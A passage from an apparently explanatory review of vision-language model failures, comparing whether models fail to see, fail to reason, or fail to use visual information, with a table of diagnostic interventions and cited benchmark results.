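If the encoder didn't change, even a narrow gain shows that the information was in the features, but not that the model could already use it. Fine-tuning on 800 or 1,000 examples might expose an existing ability or teach a new one. Good results on tasks unlike the training examples would suggest that the ability already existed, but such results are scarce so far.

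### What the three accounts predict

The accounts make different predictions about the same interventions. The table assumes that a model has only one of the three problems.

| Intervention | If the model fails to see | If it fails to reason | If it has the information but doesn't use it | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe the encoder's features | Low score | High score | High score | High for position and size in *Sophon*, lower for rotation |
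| Train only the encoder | Large gain | Little gain | Little gain | Gains of 87 to 94 points on disguised text in the Turing Eye Test |
| Train only the language model | Little gain | Large gain | Large gain | Gain of 66 points on BedBench's colour counts, almost none on the Turing Eye Test |
| State the true facts in text | Large gain | Little gain | Large gain | Gain of about 40 points in *Sophon*, none for GPT-4o on landmark directions in SPACE |
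| Give the model its own description as text | Little gain | Little gain | Large gain | Gain of 39 points on BedBench's most common colours |

Stating the facts in text can't distinguish a failure to see from a failure to use what was seen, because either failure predicts a large gain. Training the language model can't distinguish a failure to reason from a failure to use information. Only the last test can separate a failure to use information from the other two, and the evidence from that test comes from one fine-tuned model answering one kind of question.

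The accounts are also harder to separate if one part of a model can make up for weaknesses in another. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues studied three VLMs and found that the language model can enrich weak visual features. A gain from training the language model could therefore come partly from better visual processing, even though the encoder didn't change.

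*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) suggests looking at individual questions, where researchers can read the position a model has internally assigned to an object and compare it with the model's answer. If both are wrong in the same way, the language model probably based its answer on incorrect position information. If the internal position is right but the answer is wrong, the error probably arises later in the model's processing.

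That method requires access to a model's internal features, which companies don't provide for their leading models. The probing and feature-altering experiments described here all used open models, most of them small. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, outside researchers can run only the tests that change its input, such as replacing an image with the facts about the scene or with the model's own description of it.
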